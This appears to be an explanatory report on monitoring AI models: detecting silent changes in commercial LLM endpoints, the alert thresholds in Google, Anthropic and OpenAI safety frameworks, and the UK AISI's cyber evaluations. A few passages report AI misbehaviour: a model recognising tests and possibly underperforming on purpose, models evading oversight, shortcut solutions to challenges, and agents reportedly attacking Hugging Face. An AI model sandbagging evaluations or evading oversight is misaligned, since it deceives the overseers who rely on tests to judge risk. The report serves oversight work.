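To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They made each version by training the model a little further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them, and the changes ranged from barely noticeable to severe. The knowledge test in the table has 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra.

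| Method | Area under the ROC curve (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Small knowledge test | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The ROC curve plots the share of real changes that a test catches against its false alarm rate, at every possible alarm threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen result from a changed model has a higher score than one from an unchanged model. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

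The intervals for the first two methods overlap widely, so log-probability tracking's lead in accuracy over the knowledge test is uncertain, but the difference in cost is clear. Log-probability tracking was also much better at detecting slight damage. It reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024, while the knowledge test needed a loss of one in 16 and model equality testing needed a loss of half. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes a model very slightly.

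The token counts and prices in the paper imply that the yearly costs are for one request per prompt per hour, so collecting ten new replies to a prompt takes ten hours. Collecting a complete new sample every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

### 189 endpoints over four months

A test with a high area under the curve can still raise many false alarms at the threshold a tester uses. With hourly checks, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce nearly 90 false alarms a year for every endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues therefore set a much stricter rule when they monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months. Each hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24, and they counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means roughly that the typical token had become 2.7 times more or less likely.

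This rule must have missed many of the subtle changes that the method caught in the laboratory. It could also miss a new version if the provider moves traffic to it over several weeks, because each day would look much like the day before.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, so the raw count overstates the difference between open-weight and other models. The endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years (one endpoint watched for one year). The rest had 34 in 31.5, about four times the rate. A company that picks an open-weight model for its stability gets that stability only if it runs the weights itself or its provider does not change them.

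No provider confirmed any of the changes, so the true share of false alarms is unknown. In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some providers about the suspected changes detected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One alarm on the provider Chutes probably reflected a superficial change in how it turned tokens into text, since the probabilities had stayed the same.

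The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes a one-token check impossible there. OpenAI's own API still allowed it.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for the other endpoints. It uses prompts, called border inputs, for which the model's two most likely first tokens have almost exactly the same score. The test relies on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks among likely tokens. If the two scores differ by $g$, the odds between the tokens at temperature $T$ are $e^{g/T}$ to 1. When the scores are tied, both tokens come up equally often at any temperature.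 If a slight change to the model then moves the scores 0.05 apart, the odds at a temperature of 1 become 1.05 to 1, too small a shift to notice easily. At 0.01 they become 148 to 1, so one of the two tokens almost never appears.

Exact ties should be rare, but rounding and fluctuations between requests produce many near-ties. To find them, the tester sends very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer, called border inputs. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, the researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints.

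In the laboratory, checks that sent each of five border inputs three times reached an area under the curve of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing reached 0.88 for $67 with tuned settings and a temperature of zero, compared with 0.670 for $146 in the earlier comparison. The two comparisons used different sets of models, but the earlier one probably made model equality testing look worse than it needs to.

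The simplest alarm rule for border inputs is to report a change whenever one of the old answers fails to appear. With three requests per check, this rule would be useless because an unchanged model that picks evenly between two answers gives the same one three times in a row 25% of the time. At least one of five such prompts would therefore raise a false alarm in 76% of checks. For their trial on commercial endpoints, the researchers instead measured how far each prompt's answer shares had moved from the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged this over the prompts. A prompt with evenly split answers scores about 0.25 on average when the model hasn't changed. The researchers counted a change only when the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four, which prevents most false alarms but delays every alarm by four days.

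The trial covered 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two more changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the providers Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two providers may have done the same. This is a reasonable guess, but another company's changelog is weak evidence for it. The remaining five changes have no known cause.

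### Fingerprints from 800 requests

Border inputs are specific to one model, so the tester may have to find new ones after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a service that uses the same prompts for every endpoint. Every few hours, it sends 800 requests for a few tokens each and turns the answers into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the answers are similar. For each prompt, it measures how much farther apart answers from different dates are than answers from the same date. It then adds up the results, applies a permutation test and accumulates evidence from one fingerprint to the next, much like sequential alarms in quality control.

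In trials on their own machines, Leshin and colleagues swapped in another model family, a newer version, different serving software and weights at lower precision. The monitor detected each change at the next fingerprint. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, the monitor needed 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect the change.

The service's one clear confirmation from a provider came in December 2025, after it raised an alarm for Parasail. Parasail's staff confirmed that they had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, although Parasail had not intended to change the model. A month earlier, nearly every fingerprint of the Kimi K2 model on DeepInfra had triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests over differently configured machines.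 A customer would want to know that, but the tester learns nothing new from another alarm on such an endpoint.

### The same weights or the same behaviour

Whether a new system prompt or new hardware should count as a change depends on the purpose of the test. A customer whose software breaks does not care about the cause, but an auditor who suspects a provider of selling a cheaper model under the name of a more expensive one needs a test that responds only to changes in the model itself.

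Wang and colleagues built such a test, which offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one it picks. In their 15 comparisons with altered system prompts, it gave one false alarm, while model equality testing gave ten. It also told apart all 630 pairs of different models. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions and gave no false alarms in 16 controls, though that few controls is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of 17%.

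Partial substitution is harder to catch. A provider that answered 60% of requests with GPT-5.4 mini and the rest with the full GPT-5.4 passed the test of Wang and colleagues. They argue that having to serve the real model so often limits a dishonest provider's gains, but 60% of the possible savings seems enough to motivate cheating. For detecting lower numerical precision, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of queries needed as about $3/(\epsilon q)$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of requests that go to the cheaper version and $q$ is the chance that one of its answers reveals the substitution. For a small model with one request in ten going to a 4-bit version, a good probe with $q = 0.42$ needed about 72 queries. On another probe, $q$ was only 0.06, barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

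### When to rerun the capability probes

Chauvin and colleagues propose using their cheap check as a first stage that triggers more thorough tests. In a capability monitor, the tester would rerun the capability probes whenever the check raised an alarm. At the alarm rate in their field study, that would add about one run per endpoint per year.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a similar routine, with test items sorted by risk category, for companies that build on other firms' models. If the results in one category drift past a limit, the company adapts its prompts or switches to a fallback, then validates the system again. The limits depend on how much breakage each application can tolerate.

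The alarm does not show whether the model became more or less able. Gao and colleagues found that their distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed on a set of programming problems, regardless of which endpoint did better. In one case, two versions of a Llama model were far apart although both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish. *RADE* (2026) measures drift as the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions, for instance from an answer to a refusal. It treats a change as a reason to inspect those requests, since the update may have improved the outcomes.

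If a pass rate moves but the test detects no change in the endpoint's output, the tester should first suspect the harness, the checker or chance. A tracker like MarginLab's cannot separate the model from the software around it, so a cheap check of the API would narrow down the cause.

Capability probes also have to run on fixed dates, even when the detector finds no change, and whenever a better harness or a larger budget comes into use. The tools and budget that users give a model can raise its pass rate, as AISI's cyber tests showed for the budget, but they don't change how it answers the letter "x", so a tester who waits for the endpoint to change would miss such gains.

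## Alert thresholds in company safety frameworks

For a few dangerous abilities, the largest AI developers have decided in advance how to respond to a worrying test result. Their policies consist of if-then commitments: if a model has a certain ability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before going further. Policy writers call such an ability a tripwire capability. One example is the ability to help someone with little training build a biological weapon, and the matching safeguard might be stronger protection of the model's weights against theft.

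Sixteen companies agreed to adopt safety policies at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the three that already existed, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies commit to checking whether their models are approaching dangerous levels of capability, because a developer who discovers a dangerous capability only after release has missed the chance to prepare.

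### How early the alert has to come

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, sets thresholds called critical capability levels. To define them, Google studies the main ways a model could cause each kind of severe harm and identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Google wants stronger safeguards when a model reaches one of these levels. One of the first was the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organisations with weak security.

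Google uses early warning evaluations, which are sets of probes with an alert threshold, to detect when a model is approaching a critical level. A model should cross the alert threshold before it reaches the critical level. In 2024 Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute is a single number that combines a model's size, training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms. Google estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. That fits the common practice of enlarging a model and its training data by the same factor, since the computing power needed grows with the product of the two and the square root of 6 is about 2.4.

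The test interval determines how large the safety buffer has to be. Suppose a model crosses the alert threshold at effective compute $A$ and reaches the critical level at $L$. A model that is just below $A$ at one test can grow to almost $6A$ before the next, so the alert comes in time only if

$$L \ge 6A.$$

If the buffer were only fourfold, a model could have 1.5 times the effective compute needed for the critical level before anyone tested it again. Google wrote in a footnote that it wanted evaluations it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level.

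However, nobody knows $L$ in advance, so the buffer is a forecast. The forecast is reliable only if abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute, an assumption Google calls approximate continuity. If a model crossed the alert threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause development or deployment, or add protocols such as more precise tests.

### A looser schedule

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped both numbers in February 2025. Google now planned to test its most powerful models "regularly", and any model that might be far more capable than its predecessors. It could test more often or move the alert threshold if progress made the buffer too small. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) presented version 3.0, in which the early warning evaluations feed into a "holistic" assessment of risk.

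Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on April 17, ties testing to releases. Google assesses a new frontier model in full before first offering it outside the company, though it may exempt small, low-risk releases. Later versions of the model get a simpler check after each round of post-training, based on factors such as size and general benchmark scores. Google repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The framework gives no testing interval in months or effective compute. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) had described testing "at a fixed cadence" without specifying the interval.

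Tests tied to a model's release can miss capabilities the model later gains from better tools or more computing power. Google tries to allow for this by testing with the tools and computing power it expects people to use with the model, and by watching for incidents after release. Both measures depend on how well Google foresees what users will do over the life of the model.

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, notes that Google now tracks some risks earlier. One tracked level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" their significantly undermining human control. Google defined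 a critical level in almost the same words in 2025, so the change partly downgrades that level. However, the old level was exploratory and by late 2025 had no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, whereas models at the new level get periodic risk assessments. Google set no tracked level for cyberattacks, where its alert had already been on for about a year.

### Gemini's cyber alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to set off the cyber alert, in spring 2025. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports two sets of tests, mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information. Easy challenges are at the level of a college student, medium ones a graduate student, and hard ones an experienced security professional.

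The newer set covers four skills: finding information about a target, developing attack tools, using existing tools and staying hidden. Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one trial.

| Model | Google's report | Easy solved | Medium solved | Hard solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | May 2025 | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | May 2025 | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
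| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | – | – | 11 of 12 |

On the older set, the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones.

The alert concerned a critical level that Google then defined as helping enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cut their cost to a tenth or less of what it would be with 2024 AI tools. Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached this level, because the model still failed most of the hard challenges, which Google considered representative of real attacks. But it thought that revisions over the next few months might produce a model that did. In response, the company planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. It also reran some of the cyber probes on the May version, which solved no more hard challenges than the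 March version had.

Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel, solved more medium challenges but the same number of hard ones, and the alert stayed on. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the testers had made a few challenges more realistic, and therefore harder, between tests, so the counts probably understate the improvement.

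Gemini 3 Pro then solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares this with 6 of 12 for the Gemini 2.5 models, although their model cards list 4 of 12. Google does not explain the difference. One possible cause is the number of trials, which ranged from 10 to 200 per challenge depending on the model and the difficulty. A model that succeeds in 1% of its trials has a 10% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 10 trials and an 87% chance in 200. The increase from 6 to 11 is still too large to dismiss, but readers would need the number of trials for each model to know how much of it was real progress.

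Google's experts also read the transcripts of the successful trials. In two of the 11 solved challenges, Gemini 3 Pro had found an unintended shortcut. The experts concluded that the model could probably have solved both challenges as intended, and they kept both in the count to be cautious.

By November 2025, the reason Google had given in May for ruling out the critical level no longer applied. Google now relied on a second set of 13 challenges, each a complete attack in several stages, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. The new set is a reasonable test because the earlier challenges tested single steps, and a model that can do each step may still fail to connect them. Google had also ordered the new set in advance because it expected the old one to become too easy.

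Still, 13 failures are weak evidence of inability. If the challenges were a random sample of such attacks, the model might be able to complete up to 21% of them (the 95% upper bound). An attempt that completes every stage except the last also counts as a failure, so the total can be zero even when the model is close to succeeding.

Google also changed its definition of the critical level in September 2025. A model now reaches that level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new definition more directly describes what Google wants to prevent, but it omits the tenfold cost reduction. Google's published results do not show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the critical level as defined in May.

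In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro but still met the alert threshold without reaching the critical level. In Deep Think mode, the model performed considerably worse once testers accounted for computing costs, and it showed no sign of greater ability even with large budgets. This time the company did not publish counts of solved challenges. The blogger thezvi complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had given only a quick summary.

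The missing counts matter more once an alert is on, because later models can no longer trigger it. Outsiders then need some measure of how far a model is from the critical level, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro they have only Google's conclusion. They also cannot tell whether the 2025 alert was a false alarm. Google had warned that a model might reach the critical level within months, and it reported nine months later that none had, but the definition of the level had changed by then.

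### The weapons alert that went off and back on

Deep Think also met the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, largely because of expert judgement. Fifteen experts, eight from Google and seven from outside, tried to obtain the help that an attacker with few resources would need. They estimated that the model gave substantially more help than web searches with some parts of an attack. Google could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, so it released Deep Think with extra safeguards, including blocking answers, monitoring use and suspending abusive accounts.

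Google later concluded that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. It also revised the definition and found that Gemini 3 Pro did not meet the alert threshold under the new definition, although Gemini 3 Pro was clearly better than Deep Think at one set of questions about cloning DNA. Google still kept the safeguards.

Google says the revised framework is better calibrated to real harm. That may be right, since answering questions about biology is only a small part of building a weapon. But when the threshold and the model change together, the new results can't be compared with earlier ones. Google could restore the comparison by reporting whether Deep Think would have met the new alert threshold.

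### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, the company limited access at first to trusted cyber defenders because of the model's advanced cyber abilities and gave the US government access before general release.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately against the critical level and the tracked level. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that Google's summary "cannot rule out various thresholds". In February, Google had stated that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached the critical level in any domain.

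The report also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test and does worse on purpose could stay below an alert threshold indefinitely. thezvi finds that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, but that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. He also finds many of the scores impossible to interpret. A long report can have the same fault as the short summary he criticised in February if it does not specify which score would have caused concern.

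### When Anthropic and OpenAI test again

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for tests after every twofold increase. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, OpenAI's rule would require six tests, Anthropic's three and Google's two, not counting tests scheduled by date. Testing more often allows a smaller safety buffer, so developers can set the alert threshold closer to the dangerous level and get fewer early alarms. However, it costs more and leaves less time to find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance.

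Anthropic's revision of October 2024 kept the fourfold trigger but raised the other trigger from three to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The current policy, in force since February 24, 2026, is a complete rewrite built around Risk Reports, which Anthropic planned to issue every three to six months. Anthropic thus kept regular assessments but weakened its commitment to act on bad results. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

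OpenAI dropped its compute trigger in 2025. Its revised framework covers major new models and any update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. Models are first tested with automated probes, and experts investigate further if a model reaches an "indicator threshold", a score that suggests it may have reached a dangerous level. Google's alert is similar but should go off a full test interval before a model reaches that level, while OpenAI's indicator is meant to show that a model may already be there. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would change its rules again after its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

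All three companies began with a numerical threshold for testing and later abandoned or loosened it. Effective compute has become a poor guide to when models should be tested, because it was designed to describe training, not longer reasoning or better tools. A calendar interval doesn't have this problem, but Anthropic is the only one of the three that has published one.

### "Cannot rule out" at OpenAI

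OpenAI's first framework had a scale for every risk category. As quoted in another edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, "low" meant that the risk was not yet a significant problem and "critical" was the maximum level of concern. The 2025 revision keeps only High and Critical. In cyber security, a model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level.

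The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 5, 2026) announced the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cyber security. OpenAI did so as a precaution and had not shown that the model met the definition of High.

On August 7, according to Reuters, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level, about seven months after its precautionary High classification. It limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The public version, which OpenAI began to release on September 3, refuses advanced cyber requests.

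A simple comparison of costs explains why a developer might act before it is sure. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has reached the dangerous level, $D$ the expected damage that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and $c$ the cost of the safeguards. Acting is worthwhile if

$$pD > c, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > c/D.$$

If the damage prevented is 50 times the cost, a 2% probability is enough to justify acting. A developer who waits until a model has probably reached the level will therefore often wait too long. None of the companies publishes its own $p$, so "cannot rule out" could mean 2% or 60%.

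Google eventually reached the opposite conclusion about Deep Think, that the model had not reached the critical level. Both companies added protection while they were still unsure, so neither had to guess correctly whether its model had reached that level. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards before it had established that the model needed them.

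Precaution also has drawbacks. Security staff may lose access to help they could have used for defence. The developer also has less reason to finish measuring the model, because the result would no longer change the safeguards. Without that measurement, nobody can tell how fast later models are approaching the next level.

### Counting the research that Claude leads

Another way to monitor capability is to count the work a model does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which sorts the company's own AI research and development by how independently Claude works. The share at level AL4, where Claude "leads" the work under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

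Like Code Canary's user ratings, the index covers work that no fixed set of probes can reproduce, and it can't become obsolete as quickly as Google's hard cyber challenges did. But here too the tasks change along with the model. Suppose Anthropic counted work in equal pieces and Claude led 10 of 1,000 in February. If people kept doing the other 990 and Claude also led 338 extra pieces that nobody would otherwise have attempted, its share would rise from 1% to 26% without it replacing anyone. A company that distrusted its model could also hold the share down by refusing to let it lead.

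Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A constant tendency to rate Claude too generously cannot explain the rise, because it would also have pushed the February share above 1%. A change of rater could explain some of it. If the August rater wrongly put 10% of the remaining work into the "led" category, the true share would be 18%. Anthropic could check this by having the August rater rescore the February work and people rate a sample from both months.

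The index also doesn't measure the speed of progress. Anthropic tests that separately, by checking for a sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. If Claude did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only $1/(1-0.26) \approx 1.35$ times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. But a model that led none of the work could double the speed by making every researcher twice as productive. A rise in the index is a reason to measure the acceleration, but it can't replace that measurement.

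Acceleration is harder to measure, because someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Google's definitions of it have become vaguer. The 2024 framework gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of its first critical level for AI research. Version 2.0 gave a twofold increase over the pace from 2020 to 2024. Version 3.1 refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google also says it may use information about its own progress alongside the probes, because it does not expect others to put much more effort into AI research than it does. For cyberattacks, however, it assumes that attackers may work much harder than its testers to bring out a model's abilities.

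### Unpublished buffers and the case for judgement

An alert threshold is meant to be low enough that a model will not reach the critical level before the next test. Checking this requires the threshold, the time between tests and the expected rate of progress, and Google publishes none of them. In May 2025, Google described its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels, but version 3.1 of its framework sets them "marginally earlier". A smaller buffer would be justified if Google now tested more often, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

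Google's published results for AI research don't show how close its models are to the alert threshold. Google uses RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which a score of 1 matches a solution written by a human expert. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.73, Deep Think 0.96 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.04. In November 2025, Google argued that a model was unlikely to speed up AI research meaningfully as long as its score remained low. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode averaged 1.27, and Google DeepMind reported that it was still below the alert threshold. A high threshold may be justified, since real research involves much more than these tasks.

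If a model crosses an alert threshold but Google finds it is still far from the critical level, Google may raise the threshold. This is sensible if the original estimate was too cautious, but a company could also do it to avoid an inconvenient alert. Outsiders who know neither the old threshold nor the new one cannot tell which reason applies.

Google defends the use of judgement, arguing that the science of risk assessment is still developing, that assessments will often be partly subjective, and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk to balance safety with innovation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also describes cyber thresholds as hard to set and evaluate. The forum is an industry body whose members write these frameworks, so it has an interest in flexible rules.

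The Gemini tests give the companies' argument some support, though. If solving 10 of 12 hard challenges had counted as reaching the critical level, Gemini 3 Pro would have reached it without being able to complete any of the new multi-stage attacks. The score also depended on two shortcuts that someone had to examine, and on the number of trials, which varied. Google has another reason to withhold some details, since a full description of its weapons scenarios could help an attacker.

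These are good reasons to let experts decide whether a model has reached a critical level, but much weaker ones for keeping the alert threshold secret, because crossing it only commits the company to investigate further. For example, Google could announce that it will investigate if a model solves 4 of 12 hard challenges, with 50 trials at each, and could publish a deadline for the next test, without revealing anything about the challenges. Its experts could still conclude that the model is harmless.

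A published numerical threshold would not determine how the company responds when a model reaches it. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google may consider whether other companies already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release adds little risk. This argument is correct for any single release, but every developer can make it about the others. The provision allows Google to confirm that a model has reached a critical level and still release it with weaker safeguards than it would have required if the model had been the first of its kind.

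## The UK AI Security Institute's repeated cyber tests

Google published no counts of solved cyber challenges for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes counts for models from several developers and gives each new model the same tests, so outsiders can track results over time. AISI explains that it can also switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public versions, which removes one cause of refusals.

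### Short tasks and simulated networks

AISI's older test is a set of 95 short capture-the-flag tasks, like those Google gave Gemini, in four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI usually gives each model five attempts at each task. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level. Every leading model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, according to the technology site The Decoder, so those tasks can now show only a decline.

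Even expert-level tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Another, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial control equipment.

A step count shows how far a model got when it fails to finish. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower in April 2026, but AISI saw that it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure was little evidence about whether the model could attack industrial equipment.

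Both ranges are easier to attack than most real networks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off a security alert.

### From pass rates to a time horizon

AISI expresses results on the short tasks as one number, the time horizon, which METR developed for software tasks. A horizon is measured in the hours a skilled person would need, not the model's running time, as eWeek explains in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

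The tester plots the model's successes against human completion time and fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve. In its usual form, the odds of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ are

$$\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the odds are 1 to 1.

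Suppose $h$ is 8 hours and $\beta$ is 1, so that the odds halve whenever the task doubles in length. The odds are then 2 to 1 on a 4-hour task and 4 to 1 on a 2-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so the 80% horizon is 2 hours, a quarter of the 50% horizon. With $\beta = 2$ the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon is 4 hours. In general,

$$h_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}}.$$

Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ considerably in the length of task they complete reliably. The 50% horizon, or one at an even lower success rate, is more relevant for an attacker who can retry after a failure. METR's best-known figures are 50% horizons, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on 80% horizons. The 80% horizon also has a practical advantage because it falls among shorter tasks, which a suite usually has more of.

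AISI uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to show how to read the result. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite.

### Ten attempts at The Last Ones

AISI gave each of the models below ten attempts at The Last Ones. The intervals in the last column follow from the binomial distribution.

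| Model | Reported | Finished | Average steps | 95% interval for the true completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – | 26–88% |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training.

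The interval around 3 of 10 is wide because models with very different success rates could produce that result. A model that finishes 7% of the time would complete three or more attempts in about one of every 40 sets of ten attempts, and a model that finishes 65% of the time would complete three or fewer about as often.

Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. Suppose that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally good and that three of their 20 runs succeeded by luck. All three would belong to Mythos Preview in

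$$\binom{10}{3}\Big/\binom{20}{3} = \frac{120}{1140} \approx 10.5\%$$

of cases, and all three would belong to one model or the other in 21%, far above the usual limit of 5%. The difference between 3 and 6 completions is weaker still, since chance would produce a gap at least that large 37% of the time. Only the extremes of the table, 0 against 6, are clearly different, with a probability of about 1%.

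AISI would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 30% completion rate from a 60% one. At the full budget of 100 million tokens per run, that is 4.2 billion tokens per model.

One verified completion would have been enough for an alert, however, because it shows that the model can succeed. Mythos Preview may still not have been the first model that could take over this network. If Opus 4.6 finishes one run in ten on average, ten attempts would all fail 35% of the time.

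Much of the information in the average step counts is already in the completion counts. Mythos Preview's ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three finished runs account for 96 of those steps, so the other seven averaged just under 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. About four fifths of Mythos Preview's lead therefore comes from the three finished runs. One possible explanation is that there is an obstacle near the middle of the attack, and a model that gets past it tends to finish.

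The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. If AISI also made ten attempts at that range in April, the total for both ranges rose from 3 of 20 to 9 of 20. Chance alone would produce a change this large about one time in twelve, so the evidence for a real improvement is fairly good but not conclusive. AISI concludes that its estimates can change noticeably with later versions of the same model.

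GPT-5.5's count also changed. The Decoder reported 2 completions in 10 from AISI's first account of the model, but AISI's later post in May gives 3 in 10 without explaining the change. The difference of one completion is not statistically significant, but anyone following the series needs to know whether AISI ran the model again or rescored the old runs.

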